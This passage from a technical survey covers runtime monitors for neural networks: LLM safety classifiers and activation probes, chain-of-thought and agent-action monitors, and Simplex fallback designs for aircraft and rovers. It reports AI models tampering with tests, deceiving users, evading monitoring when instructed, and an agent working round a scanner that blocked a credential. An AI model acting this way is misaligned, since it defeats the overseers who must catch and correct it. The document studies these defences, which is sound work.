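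The main drawback is the extra compute needed to run the second model. Anthropic's first system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this system increased the compute needed to run the protected model by 23.7%. The system also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

A classifier that sees only a model's answer cannot judge it correctly when its meaning depends on the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used one classifier that reads the answer together with its prompt while the model is still writing. This took more compute, so they added a first monitor that needs less. In the final version, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% to the classifier.

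They set the thresholds for several of the classifiers so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection. This method needs no examples of harm. Nearly all conversations in the collection are harmless, so the refusal rate is close to an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

The table compares four versions. A serious failure is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

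| System | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused | Serious failures per million test queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The new design clearly uses less computation, but it is not clear that it improves detection. The last failure rate rests on a single failure in about 198,000 queries, and chance could explain the difference from the other systems. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. However, their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from the new design.

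Failures per query don't measure the detection rate, because many queries would not have produced a harmful answer anyway. A separate test used about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the best probe alone reduced the share of successful attacks to about 1.4%.

### Probes on a language model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as its input. The monitors for image classifiers in an earlier section compare activations with those from the training data, whereas a probe learns from labelled examples which activations accompany harm. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations x for each token by learned weights w and adds a constant b:

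score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

Probes add very little computation because the language model has already calculated the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. However, a developer has to train a new probe for each model and needs access to the model's activations.

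Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Such a prompt can contain up to a million tokens, most of them harmless code. Suppose 10 consecutive harmful tokens score 5 each and 990 harmless ones score −1 each. The average is −0.94, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt misses the request. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and outputs the highest, which is 5 in this example.

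Their results show the difference. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model with instructions to classify the prompt.

| Test | Probe that averages the whole prompt | Probe that takes the highest stretch | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
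| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Detection rate on short attacks | 86.3% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Detection rate on long attacks | 0.9% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Detection rate on attacks spread over a conversation | 36.7% | 73.8% | 86.5% |

Taking the highest value can cause false alarms on long prompts, because they contain many harmless stretches that could score high. One probe that used only its highest single-token score raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts.

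Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of the error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. A threshold that adds one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces missed attacks by more than ten points. The weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic.

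A probe can also pass uncertain cases to a language model and classify the rest itself. In one combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 8% of the prompts. The combination had a lower measured error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty was large enough that the true order might differ. Google used these findings when it deployed probes on Gemini.

Probes need labelled examples, which are scarce for behaviour that a model rarely shows. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether many normal examples can make up for this shortage. They trained spam detectors on 1 to 10 spam emails, with either an equal number of normal emails or 1,750. The larger set raised the detection rate of the five best probes by about 9 percentage points on average, at a false alarm rate of 1%. In a similar test on dishonest answers,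 the gain was only about 3 points. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that spam is an easy concept for a language model. Probes for subtler misbehaviour may therefore need more examples.

### From a verifier's score to an alarm

Classifiers and probes can update their scores while a model is still writing. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple way to turn such scores into an alarm with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. After each step, a separate model called the verifier estimates the probability sₜ that the output so far is safe or correct. A step can be a token, a line of reasoning or a whole reply. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where

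sₜ < λ.

The threshold λ is the same at every step. With λ = 0.4, an answer with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 triggers the alarm at the third step.

Every step is another chance for a false alarm. If each step of a correct answer had an independent 1% chance of triggering one, 18% of correct answers with 20 steps would do so. Schirmer and colleagues therefore limit the false alarm rate for whole answers. An answer triggers an alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ, so calibration needs only the lowest score of each answer:

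1. Collect n answers that are known to be safe and resemble those in service.
2. Run the verifier on them and record the lowest score of each answer.
3. For any threshold λ, let R(λ) be the share of these lowest scores that are below λ.
4. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate ε and take the largest λ for which

   n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

If k of the n recorded lowest scores are below λ, the left side equals (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 99 safe answers and ε = 0.05, k can be at most 4, so λ is the fifth-smallest of these scores. As in conformal prediction, the lowest score of a new safe answer is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 5% probability of being among the five smallest and triggering a false alarm.

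This guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets. A developer has only one set, and if its answers are unusual, the true false alarm rate could be 8%. To allow for this, the paper's second method calculates an upper confidence bound U(λ) on the true false alarm rate and takes the largest λ for which U(λ) ≤ ε. The false alarm rate then stays within ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. With the same 99 answers and δ = 0.1, the paper's bound allows only one recorded score below the threshold instead of four. The stricter guarantee therefore lowers the threshold, and the monitor misses more unsafe answers.

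Neither method guarantees detection. A verifier that produced random numbers would satisfy both guarantees while detecting only about 5% of unsafe answers. A developer can instead limit missed detections by calibrating on unsafe answers and choosing the smallest λ that keeps the share of misses within ε, but this does not limit false alarms. Keeping misses to 5% on average requires at least 19 unsafe examples, and a model that is right 90% of the time must answer about 190 questions to produce them.

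Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, where a wrong solution counted as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and the much smaller Mistral 7B solved 26%. The simple threshold kept false alarms within the chosen limits for both. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, it detected more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions. When the monitor used Mistral's own token probabilities instead of a verifier, the detection rate was only about 50%.

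The choice of verifier mattered just as much for harmful text. With a verifier trained for the type of data in the test, the monitor detected almost all harmful answers. With Llama Guard, the detection rate stayed below 80% on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies.

The paper also compares the threshold with the e-valuator, which accumulates evidence over all steps. At each step, it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are for a wrong solution than for a right one. In its strictest form, it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/ε, which is 20 for ε = 0.05. If the ratio is exact, its expected value for right solutions is 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. In practice, the program has to learn the ratio from data. On Mistral's solutions, the strictest form exceeded its false alarm limit when the limit was set to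 5% and 10%. The e-valuators detected more wrong solutions overall, but later. The simple threshold typically raised its alarm about halfway through a solution, which saves computation and shows the user less of a bad answer.

The guarantee has the same limits as conformal prediction's. It can fail if users start asking for different things, and long answers may trigger many more false alarms than short ones.

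### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought can reveal a plan that its answer leaves out. To catch such plans, a second language model reads the reasoning, often along with the actions, and returns a suspicion score. This takes more compute than reading the answer alone, because the reasoning can be much longer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that such a monitor caught models tampering with tests in coding tasks, deceiving users, or giving up on hard problems.

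*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models questions with misleading hints to measure how much reading their reasoning adds to reading their answers. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. In another 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it, so a monitor would need some other signal, such as the model's activations.

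*A False Average* (2026) tested a monitor on three agents working on 27 tasks. In some runs, the agents had instructions to cheat by taking a shortcut. The monitor detected 83 of 84 such shortcuts (99%), but it also flagged 8% of the honest runs of two agents and 26% of the third agent's. The shortcuts were easy to see in the agents' commands. In other runs, where the written reasoning looked innocent, a monitor given only the actions detected 126 of 127 shortcuts. The high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the written reasoning helped the monitor detect cheating.

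The false alarm rates were uneven because many runs had tied scores. The monitor scored most honest runs between 0.0 and 0.1, and the threshold fell on a value that many runs shared. If 74% of honest runs score 0.0 and 26% score 0.1, for example, a threshold can flag 26% of them or none, but nothing in between. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for monitors that judge planned actions, tries to avoid such ties by instructing the monitor to give a precise score from 0 to 100 and discouraging multiples of 5 or 10.

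A monitor of this kind depends on the model continuing to write revealing reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced tests of this property and of how it changes with more reasoning and more training. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had significantly lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

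OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and can better control what it writes there. According to Forkast, the score for this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, the model sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment, which it says takes significant computing power. It also wants ways to check alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

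The decline also makes it harder to compare models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If both models misbehaved 100 times and the monitor detected 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would also receive half as many flags. OpenAI cites other alignment tests in which Astra improved, and these are stronger evidence of better behaviour than the flags are.

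*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats the monitor's detection rate as the decisive measure, because a model's reasoning can score well on every test of its quality while the monitor still misses harmful behaviour.

### Following an agent's actions

Checking one action at a time is not enough to catch a model that bypasses a limit in several steps. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a scanner had blocked a model for long tasks from using a credential, and that the model then tried to reach the same result through smaller steps that the scanner did not recognise. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it grows, checks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit, and can pause the session.

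To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine if it had not timed out, so its severity rating seems to reflect what happened more than what could have happened. The account gives no detection rate or false alarm rate, though OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

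*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes several ways to feed an agent's sequence of steps to a monitor. One trained monitor receives each step as the name of the tool, its settings and its result. A fixed program converts this text into a list of numbers, and a small neural network scores the sequence. Another monitor prompts a language model with the user's request and the actions so far to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. A simpler design counts how often the agent has used each tool that appears in the training data. If the agent uses only new tools, every count is zero, and the monitor has no information to judge.

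Raising the threshold does not always prevent false alarms. *DriftNet* (2026) tested a small network that scores an agent's whole sequence of actions. The network raised 14 false alarms, and in 12 of them it gave the probability of an attack as above 0.99, so a threshold of 0.99 would have removed only two. Some of the false alarms came from harmless browsing, because opening an unfamiliar website looks much the same whether the user or an attacker wanted it.

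Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes and reports error rates for a monitor in use that checks potentially risky actions by its programming agent, Claude Code, before they run. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's current and earlier actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to get an action approved. When the monitor received both the explanations and the tool results, it missed more actions that went beyond the user's request. When it received only the agent's actions, it missed fewer but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

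The monitor has two stages, and the wording of its instructions determines how readily it blocks an action, as a threshold would. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding, so only a small share of actions requires the extra computation for reasoning.

| Monitor | False alarm rate on 10,000 real actions | Detection rate on 52 real actions that overstepped | Detection rate on 1,000 artificial data leaks |
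| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 83% | 94.3% |

With only 52 real cases, the 83% is consistent with a true detection rate of about 70% to 91%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the dangerous action but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

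Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later compared the monitor with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests for approval. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison also does not measure how many harmless commands the testers or the monitor would have blocked. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make automatic review the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

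## What the system does after an alarm

Claude Code's monitor can block a command before it runs, which leaves the user's files unchanged. A moving aircraft cannot wait, so if a monitor rejects the network's steering command, another component has to steer at once. That component can succeed only if the aircraft is still in a recoverable position.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for responding to an alarm is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed. A high-performance but unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller is the fallback. A decision module, also verified, checks the network's commands and switches to the fallback while recovery is still possible. This is a form of runtime assurance, in which the safety claim depends on the monitor and the fallback, not on the network.

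Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with the example of sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list first, and a small, verified one checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

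Control commands are harder to check because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is correct. Simplex only requires that the command leave the system in a state that the fallback can handle. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is complex, but its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had by then been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller is stable.

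The states from which the fallback can keep the system safe form the recoverable region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it precisely. Let s be the system's state, β(s) the fallback's command in that state, and f(s, a) the next state after a command a. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states for which

- R contains no unsafe state;
- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

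If the fallback takes over while the system is in R, the system stays in R. The decision module can therefore accept a command a from the network whenever f(s, a) is in R.

Phan and colleagues apply this to a simulated rover that has to avoid obstacles. The fallback begins by braking as hard as it can, which stops the rover from a speed v within v²/(2a_max), where a_max is its maximum deceleration. The rover's top speed is 0.8 m/s and its maximum deceleration is 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 m to stop from full speed. It must stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, and the design adds 0.01 m for blind spots between the sensors. At full speed, a state is therefore recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. At half speed, 0.26 m is enough. The decision module simulates each of the network's commands for one step of 0.1 seconds and switches to the fallback if the resulting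 state would not be recoverable.

Few systems have a recoverable region that one formula can describe. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Islam, Murthy and colleagues, finds the region with barrier certificates, which are safety proofs similar to Lyapunov functions. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut, which is to shrink the region by the greatest distance the state can move in one time step and switch when the state leaves the smaller region. This check is quick but stops the network earlier than necessary.

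Researchers are still studying such early switching. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching logic can only be as good as the description of the recoverable region. Some of the designs it reviews calculate during operation whether a state just outside the stored region is recoverable. Others verify a sequence of commands as they run, and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies the basic three-part design to path tracking, where the unverified controller can be trained by reinforcement learning.

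The safety proof requires the decision module and the fallback to run in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, so a crash of the operating system they share with the network could remove the protection. The proof also requires a known state and a model f that matches the vehicle. If the rover's brakes wear until they deliver only 0.8 m/s², it needs 0.4 m to stop from full speed instead of 0.2 m, and a decision module that uses the old figure switches too late. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore adds an uncertainty monitor that can trigger the switch even while the state is inside the usual limits. Its fallback also tolerates some physical failures.

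None of these conditions concerns the network's weights. Engineers can retrain the network, or let it go on learning, without repeating the proof.

### How early the alarm must come

The decision module in the rover example reacts within one step. Many of the monitors in earlier sections need longer, and the system keeps moving in the meantime. If detection takes t_d seconds and switching takes t_s, a vehicle that has to stop needs a total distance of

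v(t_d + t_s) + v²/(2a).

Suppose an aircraft is taxiing towards an obstacle at 25 knots. The monitor waits for ten low-confidence images, which arrive at ten a second. Switching then takes 0.3 seconds, and the brakes decelerate the aircraft at 2 m/s².

| Speed | Distance during detection | Distance during switching | Braking distance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.9 m/s (25 knots) | 12.9 m | 3.9 m | 41.6 m | 58.4 m |
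| 6.45 m/s | 6.5 m | 1.9 m | 10.4 m | 18.8 m |

At 25 knots, the alarm must come at least 45.5 m before the obstacle, and the network's failure must begin at least 58.4 m before it. If the failure begins 50 m away, the aircraft will hit the obstacle even though the monitor detects the failure correctly. Waiting for three images instead of ten would reduce the required distance to 49.4 m, just enough to avoid the collision, but the monitor would raise more false alarms. Halving the speed reduces the required distance by two thirds. Slowing down on weak evidence, as Cofer's taxiing system does, can therefore be better than waiting for strong evidence at full speed.

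Momentum can also carry a system past a limit after the switch. In *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, Wong, Schierman and colleagues simulated a jet engine in which a monitor could replace an advanced controller with a standard one. The advanced controller used a Kalman filter, a conventional method for estimating quantities that sensors cannot measure, rather than a neural network. In many cases, the engine's values moved quickly towards their limits after a fault and overshot them despite the switch, partly because the fan and compressors take time to change speed. The alarm limits therefore have to be set some way inside the safety limits.

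### Switching over and switching back

An abrupt change of controller can itself disturb the vehicle. If the network commands 10 degrees of steering and the fallback commands 2, the front wheel has to turn by 8 degrees at once. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) blends the two commands instead:

command = W₁ × network's command + W₂ × fallback's command.

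Ordinary Simplex changes the weights (W₁, W₂) from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in one step. With intermediate weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the steering command in the example would be 8 degrees. But blending takes time, and the safety proof covers only the fallback's own commands. An average can also be worse than either command. If one controller steers 5 degrees left around an obstacle and the other steers 5 degrees right, the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle when the weights are equal.

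In the original Simplex design, the network stays switched off until a person enables it again. This is safe, but after a single false alarm the system loses the network's performance for the rest of the journey. Wong and colleagues let the engine return to its advanced controller after every monitored value had stayed within its limits for one second. In one run, the fan-speed sensor read 500 revolutions per minute too low. The values returned to normal under the standard controller, the system switched back to the advanced one, and the same fault pushed the values outside their limits again. This cycle repeated for most of the run and made the fan speed oscillate.

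The one-second rule failed because normal values under the standard controller did not show that the advanced one had recovered. Wong and colleagues then added a 1% limit on the differences between measured and estimated values. These differences stayed large while the sensor was faulty, and the system returned to the advanced controller only twice. Wong and colleagues also suggest keeping the standard controller in charge after three or four rapid switches.

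Phan and colleagues avoid rapid switching between the network and the fallback by requiring a larger margin to return control to the network than to take it away. At full speed, the rover's fallback takes over when the nearest obstacle is less than 0.41 m away, but the network regains control only at 0.81 m or more. The additional 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five steps at full speed. For systems with no simple distance to measure, they simulate the network's next commands and return control only if none would trigger another switch.

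### How NASA limited the network on the F-15

NASA tested these ideas in flight with its second-generation F-15 controller. In 2006, the controller's neural network learned in flight while the flight control system imitated failures of the control surfaces, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. The network ran on a single research processor with no backup. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that this made the system simpler but added risk. The limits and safety monitors therefore ran on a separate flight-critical processor, where a failure in the network's software could not disable them.

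The engineers also limited the network's learning. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report that the weights changed only when an error fell outside a dead zone, a range of errors the network ignored. To set the dead zones, the team flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and added 20% to the largest errors they observed. If the largest error was 2 degrees per second, for example, the network would ignore anything up to 2.4. The dead zones stopped the network from constantly adapting to small errors, but they also left small real errors uncorrected. A damping term in the learning rule restrained the growth of the weights, and fixed limits on their size restricted how much the network could change the aircraft's commands.

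The last protection was a set of limits on the aircraft's state. If any value left its permitted range, the system returned to the conventional control laws. Pilots could choose between two sets of limits. The table lists some of these limits.

| Quantity | Narrower limits | Wider limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Sideslip angle | −5° to 5° | −5° to 5° |
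| Bank angle | −90° to 90° | −180° to 180° |
| Roll rate | −75 to 75°/s | −300 to 300°/s |
| Pitch rate | −45 to 45°/s | −60 to 60°/s |
| Normal acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 ft | 15,000 to 35,000 ft |

These checks need only a few comparisons, and they work for any network because they depend on the aircraft's state rather than the network's internals. The minimum altitude also leaves the pilot some height to recover. But separate ranges only roughly approximate a recoverable region, because a combination of values can be dangerous even when each is within its own range.

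The limits also do not ensure that the aircraft flies well. With one stabilator fixed in place, adaptation generally improved the pitch response but made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. An oscillation of 30 degrees per second would make formation flying very difficult, yet it would be well below even the narrower roll-rate limit.

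### Clipping, holding, freezing and handing over

Many systems have no complete second controller and rely on simpler reactions. One is clipping, which replaces an excessive output with the nearest permitted value. If the limit is 5 degrees, a steering command of 12 degrees becomes 5. This reduces the effect of a large error, but a command of 5 degrees in the wrong direction passes unchanged. Repeated clipping can also cause bad behaviour. In one of the engine simulations by Wong and colleagues, a sign error in the Kalman filter made the protection logic alternate between the lowest and highest permitted fuel flow about every ten seconds. When the monitor was active, it prevented this by switching to the standard controller.

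Holding the last good value suits brief interruptions, such as a single overexposed image. If the taxiing aircraft drifts sideways by 1.1 m each second, as in the earlier example, holding the centreline network's estimate adds an error of about 0.2 m after 0.2 seconds and more than 3 m after three seconds. The system also has to identify the last good value. If the monitor raises its alarm only after ten suspicious images, the most recent value the system can rely on is already a second old.

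If a network learns in service, the system can stop the adaptation and keep the current weights. This helps if a sensor has just begun to supply bad data, but if the alarm comes late, the bad data will already have changed the weights. Restoring an earlier copy undoes those changes, as a rollback does during training. If the aircraft has been damaged, however, the earlier weights will be wrong for it because the network learned them before the damage.

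Handing control to a person works only if that person has enough time to respond and can manage the situation. An aircraft at 25 knots covers about 65 m if the operator needs five seconds to respond. Familiarity with the failure also matters, as the F-15 tests show. Pilots rated the aircraft's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. One pilot rated two parts of the task 6 and 5 when first flying in formation with a fixed stabilator and no adaptation. On a later flight with the same simulated failure, both ratings were 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes conclude that the pilots had learned to fly the aircraft with the failure. A person who takes over after a real alarm will usually be facing the failure for the first time, and may not be a test pilot who expects it.

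A system can also continue with a reduced service, for example at a lower speed or without its riskier functions. This fails if the reduced service needs the same faulty component, as when an aircraft taxis slowly but still uses that component to locate the centreline.

That dependence is most serious in perception, where there is often no simple program that can replace the network. A fallback controller that brakes for a pedestrian is easy to write, but the decision module needs the pedestrian's distance. If that comes from the failed network, the module may judge an unrecoverable state to be safe. The rover avoids this problem because it has 32 distance sensors. Phan and colleagues assume that the decision module and both controllers have access to the full state, which is a strong assumption for a vehicle that relies on one camera.

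Without an independent sensor, the only remaining option may be to stop, which is reasonable for an aircraft on the ground but impossible for one in the air. Stopping also doesn't always end the danger. Phan and colleagues' fallback for a simulated artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's blood glucose, switches off the insulin pump. It cannot remove insulin already delivered, so a patient whose glucose is normal now may still be heading for a dangerous low. The decision module has to predict this by simulation and block the excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

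### The taxiing aircraft with a monitored network

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a complete chain from monitor to fallback for the centreline network, built using a flight simulator. The chain combines two programs, SYSAI and R2U2. Before the aircraft enters service, SYSAI runs the simulator from different starting positions and headings and at different times of day, and fits a statistical model of how far the aircraft strays. Each run takes about three minutes, so SYSAI concentrates on cases near the boundary between success and failure, where another run adds the most information. On the aircraft, R2U2 checks temporal-logic rules, typically once or ten times a second, and controls a switch between the network and a fallback.

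The numbers in the rules come from SYSAI's results. A run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within a chosen distance of the centreline. At 9 in the morning, almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 ft (9.1 m), about half did with 40 ft (12.2 m), and all did with 50 ft (15.2 m). Starting left of the centreline led to more successes than starting right of it. Most of the later analysis uses the 40 ft limit, which is eight times the 1.5 m that Boeing required of its own version. The study therefore supports the method of setting limits more than it shows that this network is ready to steer an aircraft.

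One example rule raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees persists for over ten seconds. Another rule limits the taxi speed to 5 m/s. At that speed, with a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft moves 0.87 m sideways each second, or 8.7 m before the alarm. If it starts on the centreline, 3.5 m remain before the 40 ft limit. If it starts 4 m to one side and heads outwards, it crosses the limit before the alarm. He and colleagues also give a stricter example, which tolerates heading errors of more than 10 degrees for only two seconds. The aircraft would then drift only 1.7 m before the alarm, but brief errors in the network's output would cause more false alarms.

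Both rules use the network's own estimate of the heading, so neither raises an alarm if the network reports 0 degrees while the aircraft points 10 degrees to the right. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes an extended version of the system that adds signals from a navigation system such as GPS. One of its rules requires a minimum speed along the runway, but that rule would not detect the wrong heading either, because an aircraft pointing 10 degrees to one side still moves along the runway at 98% of its speed.

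The extended version also restricts the hours when the network may operate. The designers had trained the network only on images from 9 in the morning. Earlier images were darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway. The 2022 analysis found the performance satisfactory only between about 9:00 and 13:00. The 2024 paper reports a drop after 14:00, but its rule permits operation until 14:30.

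Dirt on the camera lens shows why a more specific rule helps. The network copes with dirt in most places, so rejecting every image with a dark spot would cause many false alarms. SYSAI found two areas where the network is sensitive to dirt, one near the horizon and one close to the front wheel. A conventional program locates the dirt, and the monitor weights it by the risk of the area it covers. Temporal rules then remove brief signals before the switch reacts.

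The fallback can be a simple method such as dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction, or the system can stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator. He and Schumann add the option of trying a second neural network first. One of their two networks performs better overall, and the other is less sensitive to dirt. In an example from their 2023 version, the system switches to the second network only if that network has been inactive for 20 seconds, the time is after 11:00, and the image has been blurred for at least 10 seconds. These conditions prevent rapid switching, but they leave the first network in control for at least 10 seconds of blurred images.

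He and Schumann argue that the monitor assures the second network's performance even though that network is unverified. This is true only as far as the rules identify the conditions in which the network works, and the rules come from simulation. None of the three papers gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate for the complete monitor. The F-15 is the only example here that flew, and it used much simpler limits.

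### Shielding a network while it learns

During reinforcement learning, a network will try some dangerous actions. A shield checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. Engineers can derive a shield from a temporal-logic rule and a model of the system. Phan and colleagues note that early versions of this method required a finite number of states and actions, so they did not apply directly to a controller whose commands vary continuously.

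A shield can keep the system safe during training and still leave the network with a poor policy, depending on what the training program records. Suppose the network of a balancing robot proposes a force of 9, the shield replaces it with 3, and the robot stays upright and earns a reward of 1. If the program records that a force of 3 earned 1, the network learns nothing about the danger of 9. If it records that 9 earned 1, the network learns that the dangerous action works. If it records 9 with a penalty of −100, the network learns to avoid that force without the robot ever applying it.

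Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller must keep upright. In one version of training, the fallback's action replaced each unsafe action and also served as the training example. In the other, the program recorded the unsafe action with a penalty and used safe actions only to end the attempt. They trained networks both ways for a million steps, then tested them from the same 1,000 starting positions without protection.

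Every test run of the networks trained on replacement actions ended in an unsafe action, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps. The networks trained with penalties completed all 1,000 runs. The result held for two learning algorithms, and choosing the safe replacements at random did not help. A shield left in place during testing would have kept the networks trained on replacement actions safe, but it would have intervened constantly. The experiment covers one simple system and compares only two ways of recording unsafe actions, so it does not rule out a shield that replaces the action and also records a penalty for the original proposal.

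The same principle lets a network improve in service after control switches to the fallback. While the fallback drives the rover, the network continues to propose commands that the rover does not carry out. A simulation calculates what each command would have done, and the training program penalises those that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over 456 times, which provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions.

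| Training updates in service | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that ran out of time | Runs that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

The improvement was large, and greater than that from 3 million further steps of ordinary training. The number of runs that timed out rose before it fell, so the network may have become overcautious for a while. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so a rover that met new ones might improve less. After all the updates, 8 runs in 1,000 still needed the fallback.

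### What sector rules and guidance require

Most documents on monitors for neural networks are guidance or voluntary standards. An aircraft still needs certification before it may carry passengers, but He and Schumann point out that the established software standard, DO-178C, covers only conventional flight software. An applicant who wants to use a neural network must therefore demonstrate safety another way.

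In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for the least autonomous class of machine-learning applications. According to the objectives that He and Schumann list from it, an applicant should decide whether the evidence about the network's training and its explainability is sufficient. If it is not, the applicant should establish other ways to reduce the risk. A monitor with a fallback is one such way, but the guidance does not prescribe one for every network.

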